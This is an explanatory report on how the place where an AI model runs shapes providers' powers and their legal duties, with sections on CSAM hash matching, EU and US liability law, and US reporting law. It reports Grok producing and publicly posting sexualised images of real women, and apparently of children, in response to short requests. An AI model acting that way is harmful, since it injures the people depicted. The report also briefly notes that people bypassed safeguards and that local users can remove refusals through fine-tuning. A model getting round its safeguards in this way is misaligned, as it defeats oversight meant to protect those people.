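# How the Location of Inference Shapes What AI Providers Are Responsible For

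## Where can an AI model run, and who can see or stop what it does there?

Inference means running a trained AI model on an input, such as a question or a photograph, to get an output. It can happen in the model developer's data centre, on another company's servers, on a phone or on a home computer. The output may be much the same in each case, but the location determines who can read a request, refuse it, correct the model later, block a user or withdraw the model. Many legal duties of technology companies depend on powers like these. When inference moves, do a provider's duties depend on the new location itself or on the powers the provider has there?

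In this report, a "developer" makes a model, and a "third-party host" runs or stores a model that someone else made. "Provider" covers both and means anyone who makes a model or its outputs available to users.

Training an AI model produces a very long list of numbers called weights. To run the model, a computer turns the input into numbers, combines them with the weights in a huge series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result into words or pixels. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without asking the developer. The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* gives the example of ChatGPT and Claude users, who only exchange messages with a model on someone else's servers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download.

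Having a model's weights is useful only to someone whose computer can load them. A small model with 2.6 billion weights takes up about 5 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and the largest models need hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers shrink models by quantization, which rounds each weight to fewer digits. At 4 bits per weight, the small model takes up 1.3 gigabytes. *Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes how this kind of rounding let expensive home computers run DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that needs several servers in its full form.

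### Five arrangements

Most people use AI through a developer's cloud API, which sends their requests over the internet to a model running on the developer's servers and returns its answers. By default, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to detect abuse. These logs may include prompts, responses and the results of automatic checks. Business customers can apply for "zero data retention", which keeps their content out of the logs. OpenAI also routinely withdraws models. It gave notice on 2 June that it would shut down three image models on 1 December 2026. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for image models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster shutdown.

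Providers can also withdraw a model abruptly. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from both, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Anthropic disputed the grounds for the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) but complied. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for every customer. It then trained an automatic filter to block the method of bypassing Fable's safeguards that had worried officials. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the filter blocks this method more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Access returned on 1 July. If the weights had been public, neither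 the shutdown nor the new filter would have affected downloaded copies.

Once a model's weights are published, other companies can host it and sell access. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight model, and the benchmark *Token Arena* (2026) covers 19 endpoints for it (addresses that accept requests) at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and smaller firms. OpenAI need not know about any of those requests. Hosts vary a good deal in how closely they monitor use, depending partly on whose model the customer picks. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, keeps all traffic to Fable 5 for up to 30 days, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. It keeps traffic to OpenAI's closed models only when a filter has flagged it, and it exempts gpt-oss-120b from that retention rule. AWS does not share the traffic it keeps with the developers. It can also suspend a customer who breaks its terms.

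Other hosts monitor less. DeepInfra generally logs only metadata, such as the cost of a request, but reserves the right to look at a small portion of requests for debugging or security. Hugging Face, best known as a repository for open models, also routes requests to hosts. It doesn't store the requests or responses, and its *Security & Compliance* refers users to each host's policy.

A cloud company can also run the hardware without being able to see the data. In confidential computing, the server's processor keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a sealed area that the operator's staff cannot inspect. Before sending anything, the user's device can check cryptographic proof of which software runs there. Some companies aim for a similar result by other means. AWS describes its service as having "zero operator access", subject to its abuse checks. OpenAI's *Offering Zero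 Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a design that leaves content on the customer's own infrastructure, or under encryption keys that the customer controls. Automated systems still search the content for patterns of misuse, but OpenAI's staff receive only the type and severity of an alert. All these designs limit what the operator can see but leave most of its other powers intact. The operator still writes the software, so it can put a filter inside the sealed area, replace the model or close an account.

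A company can also ship an on-device model by installing the weights on a customer's phone or laptop, where the model then runs. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of the field, weighs faster answers and more privacy against the device's limited computing power, memory and battery. In *Less Is More* (2026), the makers of Palabrita, a word game for phones, say they chose this approach because they pay no fee per query and have no server log that a court could demand. On their test phone, a Pixel 7 Pro, a model with 2.6 billion weights ran at 30 tokens (word fragments) a second.

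The company still chooses the model, can build a filter around it, and can usually replace it with the next update. These powers are weaker than a cloud developer's because an update reaches only the devices that go online and install it. The phone's owner also has a copy of the weights. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, the KU Leuven cryptographers Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe how they extracted one of Apple's neural networks from an iPhone and ran it on other machines.

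Someone who downloads open weights to their own computer has every power that the cloud developer had. They can switch off any filter that came with the model, or fine-tune the model (train it further) until it stops refusing. Sokhansanj points out that an outsider could monitor such use only by hacking into the machine. Both sides of the open-weights debate agree that developers cannot take back control of weights they have released. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which sells closed models, wrote in July 2026 that nobody can withdraw weights after their release. The industry letter defending open weights that Microsoft (2026) published concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control.

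Users who download a model's weights still depend somewhat on other companies. Weights are useless without file formats, conversion scripts and software to run them, and *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) traces how a few parties control where users get these things. A repository can stop new downloads, but it has no control over copies people have already downloaded.

| Arrangement | Who can see a request? | Who can block one? | Who can update the model? | Who can suspend a user? | Who can withdraw the model? |
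|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's cloud API | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, for everyone at once |
| Third-party host running open weights | The host | The host | The host, for its own copy | The host, from its own service | The host, from its own service; other copies remain |
| Cloud that its operator cannot read | Only the user; the operator sees that a request arrived | The operator, through a filter inside the sealed area | The operator | The operator, with little evidence to go on | The operator |
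| Shipped on-device model | The user; the company only if its software reports back | The company, through a filter it ships in advance | The company, on devices that accept updates | The company, if the feature needs an account | The company, on devices that accept updates |
| Open weights on the user's own machine | The user | The user | The user | Nobody | Nobody |

### How providers recognise illegal images

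Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is an exception to privacy promises that cover other content. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* defines it as images, videos or computer-generated content that depict the sexual abuse or exploitation of children. OpenAI scans every image that API customers submit and keeps any flagged image for a person to review, even under zero data retention. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes users who upload CSAM and ask the model to describe it, and others who try to make the model generate it. The company bans these users and reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US body that collects such reports.

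Companies use hash matching to find copies of known images. A program computes a short fingerprint of a file, called a hash, and compares it with a list of hashes of files already identified as illegal. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, distinguishes cryptographic hashes, which match only exact copies, from perceptual hashes, which can also match very similar images, such as resized or compressed versions. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends two perceptual hashes to developers, Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Meta's PDQ. Hash matching compares images, not the things in them, so two very different photographs of the same object will not match. It also misses newly made pictures, because their hashes are not on any list.

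Perceptual hashes also err. NeuralHash, the neural network that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel took from the iPhone, computes a 96-bit fingerprint. If it spread images evenly over all possible fingerprints, one would have to hash about 2^48 images (280 trillion) before two matched by chance. Among photographs of faces, they found matches between visibly different pictures after about 2^16, or 65,000. They also found near-matches in PhotoDNA, and many altered copies that NeuralHash should have matched but did not. Apple reproduced the NeuralHash results. A chance match between two portraits is different from a false match against a list of abuse images, and companies usually have a person check before they accuse anyone. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the figure that the European Commission has repeated for PhotoDNA, at most one false positive in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and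 Preneel traced that number to a 2019 report by PhotoDNA's co-creator, which gives no method for it.

Detecting new material requires a classifier, a model that estimates whether an image or text belongs to a forbidden category. It gives a score, and the company decides how high a score triggers action. Lowering that threshold catches more abuse but also flags more innocent material. Thorn, a non-profit that sells detection software, reports in *Today, the internet is Safer* (2026) that its product processed 415.4 billion files in 2025. About 1.46 million matched known hashes, and classifiers flagged another 3.84 million as possibly new abuse material, though these are not confirmed cases. At this scale, even rare mistakes are numerous. If the classifiers had examined every file and wrongly flagged just one in 100,000, they would have made more than four million errors.

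### One photograph, five routes

Suppose a parent wants to remove a stranger from the background of a holiday photo of two small children on a beach.

With a cloud API the parent, or more likely a photo app acting for the parent, sends the picture to the developer. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) dates its current editing models, GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst and Flare, to 4 November 2026. OpenAI scans the upload, and hash matching should find nothing because the photo is new. The classifier then scores the photo, and if children in swimwear push the score too high, an employee will look at it. Otherwise the request may stay in the abuse logs for up to 30 days. The app's operator sees whatever passes through its own servers, and OpenAI encourages it to attach a stable identifier for each end user.

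If a user sends the same photo to a third-party host running an open-weight editing model, the host receives the photo, but the model's developer never learns that it exists. AWS checks image inputs and outputs for apparent CSAM, and may block the request, review the picture and file a report. A smaller host may record little beyond the cost of the job. If a router such as Hugging Face passes the request on, it also handles the photo briefly.

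In a sealed cloud, the operator learns that an account sent a request, when it was sent, and how large it was. A filter inside the cloud may block the edit, and the system may send an alert that gives a category and severity but doesn't include the picture. How much this protects the parent depends on the exceptions. Under OpenAI's preview, for example, an image that the scan flags as possible CSAM still goes to a human reviewer.

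When the model runs on the phone, the photo stays there. If the company built in a filter and it wrongly blocks the photo, the parent sees a refusal and nobody else is told. That is the company's choice, since it could have designed the phone to check the photo and report the result, which engineers call client-side scanning.

When someone runs an open-weight model on a home computer, the repository may have a record of the earlier download, but nobody else learns anything about the photo they process with it. A person who uses the same model to make abuse images has the same privacy, and nobody else is in a position to check those images against known hashes or run a classifier on them.

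In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, founder of the web-publishing system Drupal, assigns responsibility for testing and release decisions to the developer, for file integrity to the repository, for permissions and deployment to whoever builds the product, and for deliberate misuse to the user. The rule in his title fits the table well. However, Buytaert openly supports open weights, and his rule is lenient toward developers who publish them, since they control nothing after release. He accepts that for a dangerous enough model, the release could be the last moment at which anyone had meaningful control.

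Another difficulty is that providers choose where their models run, and so choose their own powers. Two companies might sell the same photo editor, one running it on its servers and the other inside a phone. If duties follow present powers, the second company owes less because of its own decision, perhaps made to protect its customers' privacy or to avoid the duties. If duties follow the place, the law has to say what kind of place an AI service is, and the older categories fit awkwardly. For example, hosting safe harbours, which protect a service from liability for content its users store, assume that the users made the content.

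## Is an AI provider a protected host or the author of what its model produces?

Internet liability law took shape when users wrote things and companies stored them. The European Union and the United States both shield companies in that role, on different terms. With a generative model the roles are less clear, because the user types a request and the company's system produces the text or image. The few courts that have considered the question have mostly treated the output as at least partly the company's own. Nearly all of them ruled at an early stage, before the parties had proved any facts.

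### In the EU, a host is safe until it knows

Keller and Barata note in *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* that the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) keeps the basic structure of a directive from 2000. Article 6 covers services that store information a user provides, at that user's request. The host is not liable as long as it lacks actual knowledge that the content is illegal. Actual knowledge means awareness of specific illegal content, so a general sense that some users misbehave isn't enough. Claims for damages have a lower bar, because the host loses its protection from them once it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once the host knows, it must promptly remove the content or block access to it.

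Hosts often learn of illegal content from complaints. Under Article 16, a complaint counts as knowledge if it is precise enough for a careful host to see the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A court can order a host to end an infringement even when the host owes no damages.

Under Article 8, EU states may not require intermediaries to monitor everything their users store or send, "nor actively to seek facts or circumstances indicating illegal activity". A company may still search voluntarily, and under Article 7 it doesn't lose its protection merely because it did so in good faith.

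If a user saves a photograph in a chatbot account, the provider hosts that photograph, and Articles 6 and 8 apply as usual. Their protection is less certain for copies the provider keeps for its own purposes, such as abuse logs, because the user never asked it to store them.

A picture that the model generates from a user's sentence fits the exemption much less well. Recital 18, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, excludes information that the provider itself supplies, including anything developed under its editorial responsibility. The provider can reply that its system follows the user's instructions automatically and that no employee exercises editorial judgment over a given answer. This argument has some force when the model translates text the user pasted in, but very little when the model invents an accusation.

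In 2026, the Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction against Google because its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, had falsely tied two publishers to scams and subscription traps. According to Techdirt's *liability* pages, the court found that the system had confused the publishers with other companies and drawn connections that none of the linked sources contained. The court classed the overview as Google's own content and held Google to be a direct infringer.

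If other courts follow the Munich court, Article 8 will not help AI providers much either, because it concerns information that an intermediary transmits or stores. A national law requiring a company to check what its model produces would then be harder to challenge than one requiring it to check what users upload.

### In the US, the question is whose information it is

Section 230(c)(1) of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US statute, bars anyone from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that came from another "information content provider". If someone defames a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the author but not Meta. Since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), courts have applied this even where the service knew about the post and left it up. Section 230 has no equivalent of the European duty to remove content on notice.

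Subsection (f)(3) defines an information content provider as any person or entity responsible, "in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A single post can therefore have several providers, and a company that helped to create it cannot claim protection under (c)(1) for its own contribution.

Almost every website shapes what its users post to some degree, so the courts needed a way to tell help from authorship. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, set out a test in a 2008 case against the flat-sharing site Roommates.com. The site made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and then filtered listings by the answers. The court held that the site had helped to develop unlawful housing discrimination and lost its protection for those features, but kept it for the free-text box,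 where users wrote whatever they liked. Under this material-contribution test, a service loses protection only if it contributes to what makes the content illegal.

Under subsection (e)(1), Section 230 cannot impair the enforcement of federal criminal statutes, expressly including the child-exploitation laws. Subsection (c)(1) therefore does not protect a company from federal prosecution for knowingly keeping CSAM, no matter who uploaded it, and federal law also requires the company to report the material. The exception generally does not extend to private plaintiffs or to states enforcing their own laws, which together have brought most of the cases about AI.

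A file that a user uploads to a chatbot is clearly information from someone else, so Section 230(c)(1) protects the provider against civil suits over it. Whether the chatbot's answer also comes from someone else is disputed.

### Arguments over generated output

Those who argue that Section 230 protects AI providers can point to its text. Its definition of an online service includes software that will "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", and a chatbot that summarises ten web pages does roughly that. Justice Neil Gorsuch discussed this phrase in February 2023, during oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a Supreme Court case about YouTube's recommendations of terrorist videos. He said that AI now writes poetry and polemics, which goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting content, and he assumed that Section 230 would not protect such output. His remark was a hypothetical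 and is not binding, and the Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

A related argument holds that a model's output is a remix of third-party information, because models learn from text that other people wrote. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* gives two replies. First, the argument should fail when a plaintiff can show that the false statement did not exist before the chatbot produced it. Second, as the law professor Eugene Volokh has pointed out, people also build sentences from words and patterns they have encountered before, and this does not excuse them from liability for libel.

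The defenders have a stronger argument when they focus on the user. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, argues that content-neutral features deserve protection because they carry out what users want. It draws on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court found Twitter not liable for recommending Islamic State posts. The analogy is loose, because Twitter was passing on posts that others had written. Still, the material-contribution test depends on who supplied the illegal part, and sometimes that is clearly the user. The user supplies all of it when pasting in a libel and asking for a French translation, but none of it when the model answers a neutral question with an invented criminal record.

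Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, says it does not cover AI output. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to make this explicit, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it (Fortune, 2025). The lawyer Collin Walke told Fortune that courts tend to interpret Section 230 as broadly as they can, and that Hawley drafted the bill because he expected them to do so again.

### What the courts have decided so far

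*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) was an early test, although the ruling did not depend on Section 230. A mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot over its conversations with her teenage son, who had died by suicide. A federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the judge found it plausible that the company owed a duty of care, given the foreseeable risks of a chatbot that imitates a person. The judge left the company's free-speech defences for later. The mother's claims concerned how the company designed and ran the product, so she did not need to portray it as the publisher of anyone's words.

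The clearest ruling on Section 230 came on 24 March 2026 in *Bouck v. Meta*. The plaintiffs had lost money on a Chinese penny stock after seeing fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some of which used the likenesses of well-known financiers. They alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, Meta's generative tool for advertisers. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet, 2026) describes a Reuters journalist's test that the court relied on. The journalist asked the tool for an advertisement about making 10% a week, and it produced several, with new lines about escaping life "paycheck to paycheck" through a "proven system". The judge accepted that the scammers had inspired such lines but wrote, "that language is still the creation of Meta".

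On the same day, the judge dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a suit over the same kind of fraud. The plaintiffs objected that Meta's algorithms had promoted the advertisements, and Section 230 protects promotion. Meta used AI in both cases, but the outcome depended on whether the AI had written the advertisement or only helped to spread it. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, suggests reading *Bouck* to mean that the statute may cover material a model repeats verbatim but not material it newly creates.

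The *Bouck* plaintiffs still lost. On 11 June the judge held that if Meta had made false statements that led people to buy shares, the case was really a securities case, and a federal statute bars such class actions under state law. The plaintiffs' answer to Section 230 had therefore defeated the rest of their claim. Another judge in the same district followed this reasoning in two similar suits in July. The Section 230 ruling shows how a generative tool can lose that law's protection, but Meta hasn't had to pay anyone.

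In *Bouck*, Meta also said that no person had known the advertisements were fraudulent, because software had reviewed them. The judge found this "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use software. He added that Meta might have learned of the fraud even earlier, when a scammer asked the tool for an advertisement with a celebrity and a secret chat room. Tushnet objects that this reasoning penalises companies that use automated review compared with those that have no review. The objection applies with more force to AI providers, because a provider whose servers process every prompt has many more chances to "know" something than one that has arranged not to see prompts.

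On 24 July 2026, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed with defamation claims that Google's Bard chatbot had falsely accused him of sexual assault. According to Claims Journal (2026), she relied on ordinary defamation precedents at this stage and put off the novel questions about AI. The law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson sees a wider reluctance among judges to dismiss generative-AI cases early on Section 230 grounds (*Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230*, 2026).

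In August 2026 a Ninth Circuit panel led by Judge Nguyen (2026) held in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* that a company cannot immediately appeal a trial judge's refusal to grant it Section 230 protection. This makes losing an early motion to dismiss more expensive for a defendant. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, criticises the decision on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, because services will have to fight long lawsuits before any higher court considers their defence. The ruling will affect an ordinary forum less than an AI company in California whose Section 230 protection is doubtful from the start.

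### Repositories that store other people's models

Weights in a public repository look much more like an uploaded file, since a developer or hobbyist uploads them and the repository stores them for others to download. In the EU this is hosting under Article 6, and Article 8 prevents states from making the repository inspect every upload. It is harder to say when the repository knows what it is hosting, because nobody can tell what pictures a model will produce by reading its weights. A complaint would have to rely on other evidence, such as the uploader's description, sample images or test results. The content also has to be illegal. Britain has now made it an offence to supply some image generators, and a notice about one of those would be easier to act on.

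American courts have not settled how Section 230 applies to model weights, but they have considered how it applies to app stores. In September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit over fraudulent cryptocurrency apps in Google's Play Store but allowed the plaintiffs to amend it. They had argued that Google falsely advertised the store as safe. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that the judge found Section 230 barred the claims.

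By contrast, the Second Circuit let a suit against EZ Lynk go ahead in a 2025 appeal covered by *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026). EZ Lynk ran a kind of app store for "tunes", programs that change how a vehicle runs, and the US government alleged that it had worked with the makers of tunes that switch off emission controls. A repository that merely stores models resembles Google here, but one that helps an uploader fine-tune a model for an unlawful purpose begins to resemble EZ Lynk.

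Running a model's weights is different from storing them. When Amazon runs gpt-oss-120b for a customer, its computers produce the answer from OpenAI's weights and the customer's prompt. Because subsection (f)(3) covers responsibility "in part", a plaintiff could try to name Amazon, OpenAI and the customer as creators. If the customer downloads the same weights and runs them at home, Amazon is not involved and no online service produces the answer. OpenAI may still face claims about how it made the model, but those are not claims about hosting.

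### Grok

On 2 January 2026 a South Carolina woman posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed, on the social network X. The next day she found that Grok, the chatbot built into X, had used it to make an image of her in a revealing bikini and had posted the image publicly (Hendrix, 2026, *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok Undressing Controversy*). She was one of a very large number of people affected.

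Grok's developer is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of his rocket company SpaceX. According to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026), from December 2024 paying users of X could tag Grok in a post, ask it to edit an image and get the result as a public reply. People now suing xAI say that users soon began sending requests such as "Remove her clothes". In December 2025 X opened image generation to everyone. In a letter published by the North Carolina Department of Justice, state attorneys general cited a *New York Times* count of 4.4 million images in nine days, of which at least 41%, or at least 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. DW, the German broadcaster, puts the number of sexualised images at about three million in less than two weeks, with tens of thousands appearing to show children.

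Musk's companies had every power that a cloud developer can have, because they ran the model and could read and refuse each request. They also owned the network where the pictures appeared. They could change the rules for everyone at once, and in January they limited the feature to paying subscribers. Then, under pressure from European regulators, they announced a block on editing images of real people into revealing clothing. PC Gamer's *EU investigating Grok and X over whether it made citizens 'collateral damage'* says the block applied to paying users too. The attorneys general thought that the number of sexualised images had fallen. BHRRC's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images* reports that an EU official told reporters the measures had not convinced the Commission.

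The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X on 26 January, and its case does not depend on whether X is a host or an author. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their services create for society, and to report to the Commission before they launch a feature that changes those risks substantially. In the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission asks whether X did this before adding Grok. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* lists the provisions as Articles 34, 35 and 42. These duties apply to X because it is a very large platform, so they would not have covered the same image generator in a small separate app.

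American officials have mostly used laws about the company's own conduct. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter in January that cited the state's laws on sexual deepfakes, child abuse images and unfair competition. The attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November, as Scripps News reported in *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026), relying on consumer-protection statutes. According to Popular AI's *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (2026), both states accuse the companies of misleading the public about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering the tool with inadequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. Penalties can reach $2,500 per wilful violation in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon. A promise about safeguards is the company's own statement, no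 matter who authored the images, so the deception claims largely avoid the argument over Section 230. X's safety team answered that users had deliberately got around the protections and that the company had since tightened them.

Private plaintiffs must address the authorship question more directly. Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator whom Grok had repeatedly depicted in sexualised images, sued in New York in January. In her complaint, she called such material "xAI's own creation", as The Verge reported, and described Grok as a dangerously designed product. xAI sued her in Texas the same day. By July, a New York judge had refused to pause the transfer of her New York case to Texas.

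The South Carolina woman's class action is in federal court in San José, where a judge has let the plaintiffs stay anonymous. As of August, xAI wanted to move that case to Texas too, and to pause it during related criminal proceedings. Three more plaintiffs, two of them minors, filed another *Class Action Complaint* (2026) in the same court in March. American courts have so far ruled only on procedure in these private suits, not on who made the pictures.

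xAI has also put its own answer before a court. In July it sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested on charges of sexually exploiting minors, for allegedly using Grok to make CSAM in breach of its terms. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes it as apparently the first such suit by an AI company over its own system's output. xAI says Harwood engineered his prompts to defeat the safeguards. Even if that is true, it explains only some of the images. The plaintiffs in San José describe a public feature that carried out three-word requests.

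xAI also went to court to stop a Minnesota law against AI "nudification", the making of fake nude images of real people. A federal judge refused to block the law on 31 July, the day before it took effect, and refused again on 4 September, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

The Labour MP Jess Asato filed a High Court claim against xAI in London on 3 June over fake sexualised images of her. She relies on data-protection law and the misuse of private information, and in July she asked for an order barring Grok from making more, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). Slaughter and May's *Who answers for AI* reports that her lawyers will argue that developers are responsible for how they design their tools. This argument resembles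 the approach in *Garcia*, and it would let a court hold xAI responsible even if it regarded the user as the author.

### Britain regulates the service

The regulator Ofcom began investigating X in January and was still publishing updates on the Grok case in October. As JMW's *Non-consensual intimate images* points out, it could not investigate xAI. The Online Safety Act 2023 applies only to particular kinds of service. According to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), it does not cover a chatbot that lets users interact only with the bot, does not search several websites or databases for its answers, and does not produce pornography. Ofcom could act against X because X lets users share posts, but a separate chatbot app could run the same model and fall outside the Act.

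The government responded by extending the Online Safety Act to more services. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, adds section 216A, under which ministers may make regulations to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of "AI services" to commit the most serious listed offences. Tech Policy Press' *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* notes that this power is broad because ministers could amend any provision of the Online Safety Act for the purpose. Companies that break the Act's rules risk penalties of up to 10% of global revenue, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026). The Home Office minister Sarah Jones told the Commons that chatbots such as Grok would have to remove illegal intimate images proactively or face enforcement by Ofcom.

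Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, wanted to make it a criminal offence for a company to develop or supply a chatbot that produced certain content. In the 18 March debate, transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), she complains that the government's very broad power "is not matched by substance", because everything depends on what a minister later decides to do. The Lords approved her amendments that day. According to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026), the offence would have covered material promoting terrorism, violence or threats to national security or public safety for adult users. For users under 18 the list was longer and included pornography and encouragement of suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Companies would have had to assess the risks before launch, and offenders could have gone to prison for up to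 five years.

The Commons disagreed, and on 16 April Kidron asked the Lords to insist on their version. Summaries of the final Act conflict. Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* (2026) lists a chatbot offence among the Act's measures, but Osborne Clarke and Stephenson Harwood, which both discuss the chatbot provisions in some detail, describe only the power to make regulations. The two firms are probably right, and Wiggin seems to have described the Lords' version.

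The two approaches would treat a chatbot that runs on a phone differently. An "AI service" under the new power is an internet service capable of producing AI-generated content, in whole or in part. That could include an app that sends some requests to a server, but a model that runs entirely on the device is hard to call an internet service. Kidron's offence applied to anyone who developed or supplied a chatbot, apparently wherever it ran.

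## What must a provider that runs the model look for and report?

The dispute over hosts and authors matters less for CSAM, because American law requires a company that learns of such material on its service to report it, whoever made it. The law doesn't require the company to search for it.

### The duty to report

Under section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code, a provider that obtains actual knowledge of facts showing an apparent child-pornography offence must report them "as soon as reasonably possible" to the CyberTipline, which NCMEC runs. The provider may, but need not, report facts that only suggest someone is planning such an offence. Much of the section's present wording comes from the *CyberTipline Modernization Act of 2018* and the *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), or REPORT Act.

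These offences concern pictures and videos, so an uploaded or generated image can trigger the duty to report, but a written story about abuse generally cannot. The REPORT Act added child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children to the offences that providers must report, and the only evidence of either can be text.

A provider's duty to report is less clear when the model refuses a prompt. The provider must report a request for an abusive image if it counts as an attempted crime, but may choose whether to report if the request shows only an intention to commit one. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) urges states to make clear that deliberately prompting a model for such material is a crime even when a safeguard blocks the result. OpenAI already reports requests as well as uploads.

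A provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 for a first failure if it has at least 100 million monthly users, and up to $600,000 if it has fewer. For later failures, the limits are $1 million for the larger providers and $850,000 for the smaller ones. Before 2024, the limits were $150,000 for a first failure and $300,000 for later ones, regardless of the provider's size. The REPORT Act also makes providers keep the contents of each report for a year, up from 90 days.

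The law requires much less of the report itself. Since 2018, providers have had "sole discretion" over which details to include about the user, the file or the location. A company can therefore break the law by not reporting, but is unlikely to break it by sending an unusable report.

Under subsection (f), providers need not monitor their users or "affirmatively search, screen, or scan for" offences, so a company that has arranged not to see prompts will rarely learn anything it must report. In the EU, even voluntary scanning of private messages has needed a special law.

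### Why Congress did not order companies to search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, so police usually need a warrant to look through private files. The amendment does not restrict a company that searches its own service for its own reasons. If such a company finds abuse material and passes it on, prosecutors can normally use it as evidence.

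The Fourth Amendment doesn't normally restrict searches by a private company, but it does when the company acts as the government's agent. If Congress ordered every provider to scan, defendants would argue that the scans were government searches without a warrant, and courts might exclude the results from trial. The Congressional Research Service's *The Fourth Amendment and the Internet* (2022) explains that strong encouragement may be enough to cause this problem. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association*, the Supreme Court applied the amendment to private railways that tested their workers for drugs. Federal rules did not compel the disputed tests, but they removed legal obstacles to testing and showed a strong preference for it.

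Congress requires providers to report abuse material but not to search for it, an arrangement Park (2025) sums up as "Mandatory Reporting, Not Mandatory Searching". Courts have so far accepted this. In *United States v. Stevenson*, the Eighth Circuit held that the duty to report does not by itself make an email company a government agent when it chooses to scan.

*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) dealt with what happens after a provider reports. AOL's filter had matched one of four pictures attached to an email. AOL forwarded the email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and looked at all four without a warrant. Neil Gorsuch, then a judge on the Tenth Circuit, held that NCMEC was a government entity or at least the government's agent. Congress funds it, makes providers report to it and lets it handle images that would be illegal for almost anyone else to possess. The prosecution kept its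 evidence under an exception, but in that circuit NCMEC's staff may still only repeat a company's private search. To go further, they need a warrant or an exception to the warrant requirement. The ruling also makes compulsory scanning look riskier, since companies would be searching on the government's orders and giving the results to a body that counts as part of the government.

Whether a company's employees have viewed a file can affect whether police need a warrant to open it. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that police needed a warrant to open attachments that Google's software had matched by hash, because no Google employee had opened them. The Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits take the opposite view, partly because a person must once have looked at an identical file to put its hash on the list. That reasoning does not apply to a classifier, which can flag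 images that nobody has seen before. A company that wants its report of a new image to hold up in court has good reason to have an employee view the image first.

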